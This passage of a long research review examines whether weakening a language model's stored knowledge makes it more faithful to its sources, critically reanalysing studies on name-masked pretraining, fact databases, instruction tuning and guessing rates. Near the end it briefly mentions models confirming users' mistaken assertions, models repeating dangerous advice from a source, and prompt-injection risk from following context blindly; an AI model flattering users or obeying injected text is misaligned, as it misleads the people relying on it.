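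This did little harm to the model's general abilities. Qwen3 8B's MMLU score went from 74.8% to 74.7%. The gains from the gates are harder to interpret, because more than half of the improvement didn't require a reward for correct answers. On three question-answering datasets, SPARK raised Qwen3 1.7B's average score from 59.9 to 69.1, but rewarding only the format raised it to 65.2.

The table shows Qwen3 8B's average F1 score over six datasets, with questions grouped by whether the model's memory and the passage were right. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

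| Memory | Passage | Before | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Misleading | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

The substantial gain came entirely from questions where the model did better by relying on its memory instead of the passage. Li, Huang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but under the definition used for summaries, a correct answer that the passage doesn't support is a hallucination. By that definition, SPARK made the model more factual but, on those questions, less faithful to its source.

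The last row is the relevant case for the pruning hypothesis because the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right. The gates could weaken any feed-forward layer at any word, but the average score didn't change. Training may have limited the gates because some examples rewarded using memory and others rewarded using the passage. Training them only on questions where the passage was right would show whether weakening memory helps without that conflict.

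## What if the model never learns the facts in the first place?

Training a model to forget facts, or switching off the layers that supply them, can also damage its ability to read. If the facts never enter the weights, they don't have to be removed. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by hiding names during training. Most facts concern a named person, place or organisation, so a model that never sees the names has little to attach the facts to.

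### How hiding names works

Cohen and colleagues used a name-recognition program to find the names in the training text, then replaced each one with a label consisting of the name's type and an arbitrary number. A label refers to the same thing throughout a document but to something else in the next document. When someone uses the model, the system masks the names in the source and the question in the same way, then puts the real names back into the answer.

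The table follows one sentence through these steps, with invented label numbers. GPE is the program's code for countries, cities and states.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Boxer Amir Khan, who was born in Bolton, visited California. |
| Question | Where was Amir Khan born? |
| Masked source | Boxer PERSON184, who was born in GPE27, visited GPE63. |
| Masked question | Where was PERSON184 born? |
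| Model's answer | GPE27 |
| Answer with names restored | Bolton |

During training, the model cannot predict that this boxer will be labelled PERSON184, but once the label has appeared, it can use the earlier text to predict the next occurrence. Masked text therefore offers little to memorise about people and places, while constantly training the model to use what came earlier in the document.

The masking is incomplete. After checking 50 documents by hand, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the program finds about 87% of names. They leave dates and quantities in place, and a description such as "the 44th President" can still identify someone. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" get different labels, so the model also loses some of the links between mentions of the same person in a document.

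For each knowledgeless model, the group trained a standard model with the same architecture and settings on the same text, but without masking. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The group then fine-tuned every model on each test's training questions, masking the questions for the knowledgeless models.

### Less recall, better reading

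The table shows the results for SmolLM-1.7B after 20 billion tokens. In LAMA, the model supplies a missing fact, and in SQuAD and Natural Questions, it answers questions. In FEVER, it judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in HaluBench, whether an answer contains a hallucination. Scores are accuracy except for FEVER, which uses F1.

| Test | Source supplied? | Standard | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|---|
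| LAMA | No | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD | No | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA | Yes | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER | Yes | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench | Yes | 70.4 | 80.3 |

Closed-book recall almost disappears, while every score measured with a source provided improves. HaluBench measures how well a model spots hallucinations, so the gain there doesn't show that the model would write more faithful summaries.

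The standard model also used sources poorly. Having the source raised its LAMA score by only 5 points, and it got half the SQuAD questions wrong even when given the passage. A stronger model would have less room to improve.

Scores also rose on tests that have little to do with names or sources. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the score went from 75.0 to 80.7. Masked training may therefore have improved something more general than how the model uses a source.

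Cohen and colleagues also tested the models with passages that a keyword search retrieved from Wikipedia. These results are for SmolLM-1.7B after 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Standard | Knowledgeless | Relative gain | Declined to answer: standard / knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% | 11% / 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% | 10% / 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% | 13% / 20% |

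The group describes the improvement as 20–25% across all three datasets, but on FEVER it was about 6%.

The knowledgeless model also declined more often, and Cohen and colleagues don't say whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the scores cover only the questions each model answered, the gains shrink. On Natural Questions, the standard model would have answered 35.7% of 89 questions in every 100 correctly, or about 32, and the knowledgeless model 44.9% of 81, or about 36. On FEVER, the knowledgeless model would have given fewer correct answers than the standard one, 67 against 69. (Declining can still be the better choice when the evidence is poor.)

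The closest measure of hallucination comes from a test in which the models could choose whether to search. On Natural Questions, the share of unsupported answers was 21.5% for the standard model and 13.2% for the knowledgeless model. But the knowledgeless model had a source to draw on more often, because it searched for 56% of the questions and the standard model for 41%.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence. The knowledgeless model scored 86.1 against 82.3 when they cut the evidence short, and 82.6 against 78.5 when they added misleading sentences. With complete evidence, the scores were 92.0 and 91.2. This smaller difference is more relevant to summarisation, because a summariser normally receives the complete document.

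### What masking the questions does

The two models differed in their inputs as well as their stored facts, so these results don't necessarily show that a model without stored facts uses its source better. The question "Where was PERSON184 born?" contains no cue for recalling Amir Khan's birthplace, so even a model that had memorized it would need the passage to answer.

The labels also help by narrowing the possible answers. A "where" question needs a GPE label, and the boxer example has only two, GPE27 and GPE63. The system can't answer "Boston" unless the source contains it, because it can only restore names that it has masked. Masking also removes any conflict between memory and source, since changing the place name in the article to "Leeds" would leave the masked text identical. The experiment can therefore show how well a model reads, but not whether it follows its memory or the source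 when the two disagree.

One of the group's examples shows how much masking can change a task. The claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. In the masked evidence, PERSON286 was portrayed by PERSON442, who was born in GPE861, the label for Los Angeles. The knowledgeless model correctly classified the claim as true, while the standard model classified it as having too little information. But the program had failed to mask "Jack" and "Titanic" in the claim, and nothing in the quoted evidence connects them to PERSON286. The knowledgeless model seems to have relied on the similar structure of the claim and the evidence.

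Cohen and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a standard model given masked questions and sources. They did test the reverse, a knowledgeless model given the real names. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, still above the 87.5 that the best standard model scored in the main results. Its average on three commonsense tests fell from 70.7 to 70.3, and its HaluBench score hardly changed (from 54.7 to 54.9).

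So the advantage on FEVER probably doesn't depend entirely on masked inputs. The comparison is rough, because the group doesn't say which model it used, and that model's HaluBench score is far below those in the main results. The group also didn't try real names on SQuAD or Natural Questions, the tests where a choice between a few labels should help most.

The finding that closed-book recall collapses looks more reliable. The group reports that the knowledgeless model averages 2.9% both with and without masking at use. A model that saw masked text only late in its training still scored 28.5%, which would be very unlikely if every name in the questions had been masked.

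Fine-tuning is harder to rule out as a cause. The knowledgeless models were fine-tuned for each test on masked questions, which they could answer only by reading, while the standard models could sometimes answer theirs from memory. Some of the improvement may come from this fine-tuning rather than the original training, and none of the ablations separates the two effects.

### Forgetting more doesn't always mean reading better

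If missing facts cause the improvement, models that are missing more facts should improve more. Cohen and colleagues trained several versions of SmolLM-1.7B that allow a rough check of this. The closed-book column averages scores on LAMA and SQuAD, and the other column averages scores on four tests that provide a source.

| Training | Closed-book | With a source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.1 | 43.1 |
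| Random tokens masked | 28.7 | 44.0 |
| Standard, then more training on masked names | 28.5 | 46.8 |
| Half of the recognised names masked | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| Three-quarters masked | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| All masked | 2.9 | 48.1 |

(The main results imply averages of about 51 and 56 for the first and last rows, not 43.1 and 48.1, but the gap is 5 points either way.)

In the last three rows, the models that lost more recall also scored higher with a source, but the other rows don't follow this pattern. Random masking and later training on masked names left almost the same amount of recall, yet random masking raised the score with a source by 0.9 points and later training raised it by 3.7. The model with half its names masked lost more than twice as much recall as the one with later training, but its score with a source rose by only 1.4 points.

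Later training on masked names produced about three-quarters of the full gain, while the model kept more than four-fifths of its recall. Most of the benefit evidently doesn't require losing most of the facts. But that model had extra training and presumably received masked questions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to random masking.

The group also compared name masking with other ways of altering the training text. This table gives scores with retrieved passages.

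| Training text | Natural Questions | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.7 | 77.1 |
| Random tokens masked | 36.9 | 78.0 |
| Whole spans of text removed for the model to fill in | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Names swapped for random names of the same type | 38.1 | 79.2 |
| Names replaced with consistent labels | 44.9 | 81.4 |

Swapping names is the most informative control. A model that reads about some other boxer born in some other town can't learn where Khan was born. On Natural Questions, this model gained 2.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the knowledgeless model, so the absence of true facts isn't enough to produce the full gain.

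Consistency probably explains the difference. If each mention of Khan becomes a different random name, looking back through the document no longer helps the model predict the next one. Consistent labels also remove the facts, but the model can still use earlier mentions to predict later ones. This explanation is tentative because Cohen and colleagues don't report how much the swapped-name model could recall, and it may have learned false facts in place of true ones.

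### Moving facts into a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, left the names in and moved the facts elsewhere. (They later changed "Large" to "Limited", which describes the models better.) An annotating model went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and stored 54.6 million facts in a database, each in the form

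(entity, relation) → value

An example is (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. The annotator also inserted a lookup into the text wherever such a fact was needed. The new model then trained on the annotated text with the loss

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over every token except the values returned by the database

Training rewards the model for writing the right database query and for continuing the sentence correctly once the value is returned, but not for predicting the value itself, such as "Ajaccio".

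The results below are for a model with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With the database off, the model still completed about three-quarters as many T-REx sentences as the standard model. The method discourages memorisation much less than masking names does, partly because the annotator only extracts facts that fit its format.

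*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao et al., July 2026) relaxed that format. Its database stores free-form phrases, and the model searches it with an internal vector instead of a written query. At 360 million parameters, the standard model scored 7.5% on TriviaQA, while Co-LMLM scored 31.4% with its database on and 6.0% with it off. Most of the errors examined in a version trained on more text came from retrieving the wrong fact, and very few came from misusing the right one.

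Models trained this way can evidently copy a supplied fact reliably. But their large gains mainly reflect access to the facts, since the standard models in these comparisons had no database. A fairer test of whether the missing memory helps would be to train a model with the same lookups but leave the returned values in the loss, so that it also memorised them. If that model used the database just as faithfully, the missing memory would not explain the faithfulness.

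One of Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that never learning the facts may not matter much. They gave a standard GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. Its T-REx score rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, compared with 58.7% for a model of the same size with a fact database. On biographies, the model with the database did better, scoring 23.9% to the standard model's 20.1%. A database value is also much easier to use than a news article, because it is already the answer.

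### When training repeats what the model knows

If hiding known facts strengthens a model's reading of its source, training on sources that repeat known facts might weaken it. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (*Context-Parametric Inversion*, 2024) found this effect during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three common datasets and regularly tested them on sources that contradicted their memory. The tests used altered biographies, passages about invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word.

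On one dataset, the rate at which Llama-2 7B followed the source rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks, including SQuAD, kept rising, so they would not have revealed the drop.

Goyal and colleagues tested three explanations with Llama-2 7B and the Alpaca dataset, and only the last one held up:

- **New facts.** About 5% of the examples mentioned countries or capitals. Removing them didn't prevent the fall in a test on capitals.
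- **Too few examples with a source.** Only about 30% of the examples had one. Training on those alone still led to a fall.
- **Sources the model didn't need.** The group removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the source. After that, its use of the source barely fell.

In their example, if the source says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model can name Emmy's instrument only by reading. If it says the same about Einstein, the model can also answer from memory, and the training gives equal credit for either method.

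The order of events follows from how training works. The push that an example exerts on the right answer's score is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The next table uses invented probabilities.

| Stage of training | Emmy: p | Emmy: push | Einstein: p | Einstein: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

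Early in training, the Emmy examples influence the model most, and it learns to use the source. Once it has mastered them, the Einstein examples influence it most, and it can improve on those by relying more on what it has memorized about Einstein. Goyal and colleagues prove that attention can shift towards the source and then back, though only for a one-layer transformer over two training steps. In the Llama model, average attention to the source also rose and then fell.

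Cohen and colleagues' masking turns the Einstein sentence into an Emmy sentence. Memory doesn't help a model with "PERSON12 loved playing the violin", so the model never gains an incentive to go back to memory. This explains why consistent labels helped much more than random masking, which hides words whether or not the model could have recalled them.

More recent work supports part of this account. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that, in three model families, instruction-tuned models follow a brief false statement less often than the same models before tuning. The effect is specific to short contradictions without supporting evidence, so it may not extend to full articles. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to take information from the user's text. The paper's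 2024 version reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on such text, and that marking those examples during training improves reading.

### Why training can do what pruning can't

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, studied which parts of a model change when it learns from useful sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. They provided eight documents with each question and varied how many were on the right subject.

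Models trained with relevant documents did better when a document supported the right answer. They did worse without documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more often. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* likewise reports that models store and use less parametric knowledge when tuned with a source.

In 19 of 20 comparisons, models trained with relevant documents had larger updates to attention, relative to those in the feed-forward layers, than models trained on the questions alone. Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained only the attention or only the feed-forward layers of the smaller models. The models with trained attention used helpful documents better than those with trained feed-forward layers, but were also easier to mislead.

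Training only the attention left the feed-forward layers unchanged. A model can therefore come to rely more on its source by using it better, without losing whatever facts those layers hold.

Pruning without retraining, as in Wanda or SparseGPT, has no comparable step to train the remaining heads to find "Bolton" more reliably. Those heads were trained while the model could still answer partly from memory.

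Cohen and colleagues' results therefore don't show what pruning would do to a summariser. A more relevant experiment would be to briefly train a pruned model and the unpruned original on the same masked documents, then compare their summaries of ordinary articles. If the pruned model were more faithful at the same level of copying, losing facts would have helped. If the two were equally faithful, any improvement would be due to the training.

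## Is a model that follows its source more often right?

If pruning does make a model rely more on its source, its users would see fewer unsupported statements, but they wouldn't necessarily see more true ones. Some unsupported statements are true, some sources are wrong, and many questions come with no source.

### Some unsupported details are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked the names, dates and numbers in 800 one-sentence summaries that BART wrote of BBC articles. They looked for each detail in the article and, if it wasn't there, searched for it online.

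| Type of detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, and either false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

One article referred only to "Mr Juncker", but the summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, and they would help a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

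Cao and colleagues say that more than half of the hallucinated details were true. The figure is 51% without the 55 details that came from misreading the article, and 48% with them. A model that could not add anything to its source would leave out 441 true details and 421 false or doubtful ones. It would presumably still make the 55 misreading errors. This could still be an improvement, because a false detail usually does more harm than a missing one.

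Losing stored facts might remove more of the true additions than the false ones, though. The group used related models to estimate how probable each detail was with and without the article. The false details mostly had low probabilities in both cases, so they look more like weak guesses than firm but mistaken memories.

Training can also target false additions directly. Cao and colleagues trained a summarizer with a penalty for details that their classifier labelled false. The share of details classified as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true but unsupported details became slightly more common. The same classifier supplied both the penalty and the scores, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

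### When the task calls for memory

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how much a conflict between a model's memory and its source matters in different tasks. They repeatedly asked each model which answers it accepted to questions with more than one acceptable answer. If a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others, they treated that answer as its belief. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly.

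The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first and last rows give F1 scores, and the other two give accuracy.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with an explanation | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
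| Combine memory and passage | 84.4 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 69.0 |

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy. A plausible contradiction lowered its score by about 32 points when it had to rely on the passage and 34 when it had to rely on memory. Adding an explanation to the contradiction made the model follow the passage more, which helped on the passage task and hurt on the memory task. A pruned model that relied more on its source would probably also do better on the passage task and worse on the memory task.

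In the last task, the model was supposed to report both its own answer and the passage's. When the passage plausibly contradicted the model's answer, the model gave exactly those two answers only 0.5% of the time. The F1 score doesn't reflect how rare this was, because a response that names just one of the two correct answers still scores 67.

Stronger models have the same problem. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. It was 71.8% with an absurd one, so the model could often detect that the passage was unreliable. But when it had to answer from the passage, absurd contradictions lowered its accuracy by about 31 points.

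These scores measure whether a model used the right kind of knowledge for the task, not whether its answer was true. In the memory task, an answer counted as "correct" if it matched the model's parametric knowledge.

A faithful answer can be harmful. In one of the group's examples, a passage about toothache recommended sandpaper for decay and motor oil for pain, and a model repeated this advice. The judge, GPT-4o, was supposed to check only whether the response agreed with the reference answer, but it marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. AI judges may therefore penalise a faithful summary of a bad source, which is a problem for studies that use them to measure faithfulness.

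### Does reading need memory?

The article about Amir Khan calls him "Bolton-born". To answer "In which country was he born?", a model also needs the background knowledge that Bolton is in England. Removing that kind of knowledge could therefore make a model worse at using a source, even if it can still find the right sentence.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that suppressing a model's memory stops it from comparing that memory with the passage, so it is more likely to misinterpret the passage. The evidence comes from two sets of questions with altered passages, MuSiQue and SQuAD, where an answer counts as correct if it repeats the passage's false name.

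The errors fall into three types. In the first, the model gives the same answer with the passage as without it. In the second, it switches to a wrong answer taken from the passage. The third covers all other errors. The table gives error rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with MuSiQue first and SQuAD second in each cell. COIECD is a decoding method that checks for signs of a conflict and adjusts the word scores accordingly.

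| Method | Repeats memory | Picks the wrong thing from the passage | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% / 16.4% | 5.2% / 7.1% | 13.3% / 7.0% | 32.1% / 30.5% |
| Context-aware decoding | 8.8% / 10.7% | 10.8% / 12.5% | 7.8% / 5.5% | 27.4% / 28.7% |
| COIECD | 5.7% / 7.2% | 17.7% / 20.2% | 10.7% / 7.6% | 34.1% / 35.0% |
| FaithfulRAG | 7.4% / 9.0% | 6.0% / 3.1% | 8.0% / 3.4% | 21.4% / 15.5% |

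Both decoding methods reduced errors from memory but at least doubled the errors on MuSiQue in which the model picked the wrong thing from the passage. This doesn't prove that they made the model worse at reading, because a model that reads equally well may make a different kind of error when its memory is suppressed. Suppose it can't work out which of three names in a passage answers the question. It may normally give a wrong name from memory, but pick a wrong name from the passage once its memory is suppressed.

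The total number of errors is therefore a better test, and context-aware decoding reduced it on both datasets. COIECD increased it in this table, but accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply improved totals of 29.5% and 28.2%. Results also varied by model. On MuSiQue, context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 67.6% to 63.6%.

The results for unaltered passages support Zhang and colleagues' concern more strongly. On these passages, context-aware decoding reduced Llama's accuracy from 84.0% to 81.9% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 91.1% on SQuAD. Memory and source mostly agreed, so suppressing memory removed useful support.

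Other ways of weakening memory do less damage to reading, at least on short passages. Merullo and colleagues' edit left open-book accuracy almost intact. Muting layers in ParamMute made little difference to how often the trained model followed a source that conflicted with its memory, though the model's CoQA score fell.

FaithfulRAG uses the model's memory to find relevant parts of the passage. The model first writes down facts about the question from memory, and the system finds the parts of the passage most similar to those facts. The model then answers from those parts, checks whether they are sufficient and uses the rest of the passage if necessary. This produced far fewer errors than suppressing memory did.

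However, the gain may come more from careful checking than from memory. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured average accuracy on four datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points without the step that lists the relevant knowledge, by 1.9 without the step that expands that knowledge into a short text, and by about 22 without the checking stage. They didn't test the checking stage without any recalled facts, which would have shown how much memory contributed.

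### Making a model state more of what it knows

If memory and source compete, strengthening memory should make a model follow its source less. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with methods that help a model express facts it learned in training. DoLa and ICD adjust the scores of possible next words, while ITI and TruthX change the model's internal vectors.

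The group measured truthfulness with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. To measure faithfulness, they gave the models false statements and asked questions that depended on them. In one prompt, they stated that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. The expected answer was "German". To reach it, the model had to use both false statements but also recall the spouse and her citizenship from memory.

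| Llama-2 7B chat | Truthfulness score | Accuracy with false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.6 | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 52.3% |
| ICD | 69.1 | 50.1% |
| ITI | 54.7 | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 26.7% |

Bi and colleagues found that every method made the model less faithful to the prompt, and the one that improved truthfulness most also reduced faithfulness most. All the methods made the remembered answer more probable and the supplied one less probable, the reverse of what context-aware decoding is designed to do. This supports the idea that memory and source compete.

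Stronger memory may not be the whole explanation. ITI barely changed the truthfulness score, yet it lowered accuracy with false statements by 16.6 points. The methods may have disrupted the model's reasoning more generally, and the group also counted some answers as unfaithful for being in the wrong format.

A lower score on this test isn't always bad for users, either. The faithful answer, "German", is false. Resisting the source hurts users when the source corrects an outdated or mistaken memory, but helps them when the source is wrong.

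### When there is no source

Without a source, a model that has lost a fact can answer "I don't know" or make something up. These responses have very different consequences, and the amount of knowledge stored in the model doesn't determine which one it gives.

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures the two separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, reports accuracy and what it calls a hallucination rate:

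rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This test gives the model no source, so "hallucination" here means answering wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name, although the formula leaves out correct guesses.

In October 2026, the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier version of the test, it was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

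Developers can reduce guessing without reducing knowledge. The rate for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been 92%, and Artificial Analysis reported that the improvement came without any loss of accuracy.

The firm's overall score combines the two measures by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68%, but its overall score was 46, compared with 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a guessing rate of about 69%. On the same assumption, Carbon's score and guessing rate imply that it gave fewer right answers than Fable, about 59%, but also far fewer wrong ones, about 5%.

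The same reasoning shows what forgetting would do to a model with no source. If a model answers a share k of questions correctly and has a guessing rate g, then

share of wrong answers = g × (1 − k)

Suppose pruning reduces k from 60% to 45% and leaves g unchanged.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers before pruning | Wrong answers after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 51% | 20.4% | 28.1% |

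The loss of knowledge is the same in both rows, but it adds less than one wrong answer per 100 questions in the first row and about eight in the second. Pruning could also change the guessing rate, so researchers would need to measure that rate before and after pruning. Closed-book accuracy alone, which most of the pruning studies report, doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal.

Ordinary accuracy scores also encourage guessing, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess adds 0.2 points on average to a score that only counts correct answers. If the score also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess lowers it by 0.6 points on average. Cohen and colleagues' models, which were trained without names, declined to answer more often than standard models, but pruning doesn't train a model to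 do this.

### A contract, a web search and a conversation

A summary of a contract is right when it matches the contract. If the contract requires 90 days' notice, the summary should say 90 even if most similar contracts require 30. Adding a true statement from outside the contract can also mislead, because a reader may mistake a general legal rule for one of the contract's terms. Relying more on the source is therefore a clear benefit for this task. In one legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

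But the model still needs some of its knowledge to interpret terms such as "indemnify" and to detect that a liability limit of $100 may be a misprint for $100,000. The summary should report the $100, ideally with a warning. The summary also has to be complete, because a missing penalty clause can do as much harm as an invented one. Pruned Llama-2 7B left out crucial information more often than the original model did.

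Retrieved web pages are less reliable. A page from 2016 may still name Jean-Claude Juncker as president of the European Commission, although his term ended in 2019. When memory and a page disagree, the share of correct answers is roughly

accuracy = r × s + q × m

where r is how often the model follows the page, q is how often it follows memory, and s and m are how often each is right. Since they disagree, s and m can't add up to more than 1. The formula assumes that the model can't tell which one is right and that its other answers are all wrong. In the next table, all the numbers are invented.

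| Model's behaviour | Good pages (s = 0.8, m = 0.1) | Poor pages (s = 0.3, m = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the page 60% of the time, memory 40% | 52% | 42% |
| Page 80%, memory 20% | 66% | 36% |
| Page 70%, memory 20%, neither 10% | 58% | 33% |

Relying more on the source improves a model's accuracy when the source is reliable and reduces it when the source is not. The last row shows that the gain is smaller and the loss larger if weakening the model's memory also causes some misreading.

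A model can do better than any of these rows if it can identify which pages to trust, which often takes knowledge. GPT-5.2 resisted absurd passages much better than plausible ones, presumably because it had enough knowledge to identify them as doubtful. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that blindly following the context could also increase the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a text.

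In an open conversation, there may be no document, so losing facts has no obvious benefit. If someone asks where Amir Khan was born, a model that has lost the fact can say so or guess. Its only source is the conversation, which may contain the user's mistakes. Sun, Bai and Dredze cite earlier findings that models tend to confirm whatever a user asserts, and that larger and instruction-tuned models do so more. If the user asks, "Khan was born in Leeds, wasn't he?", a model that retains "Bolton" can correct the mistake, while one that has lost it can at best say that it isn't sure.
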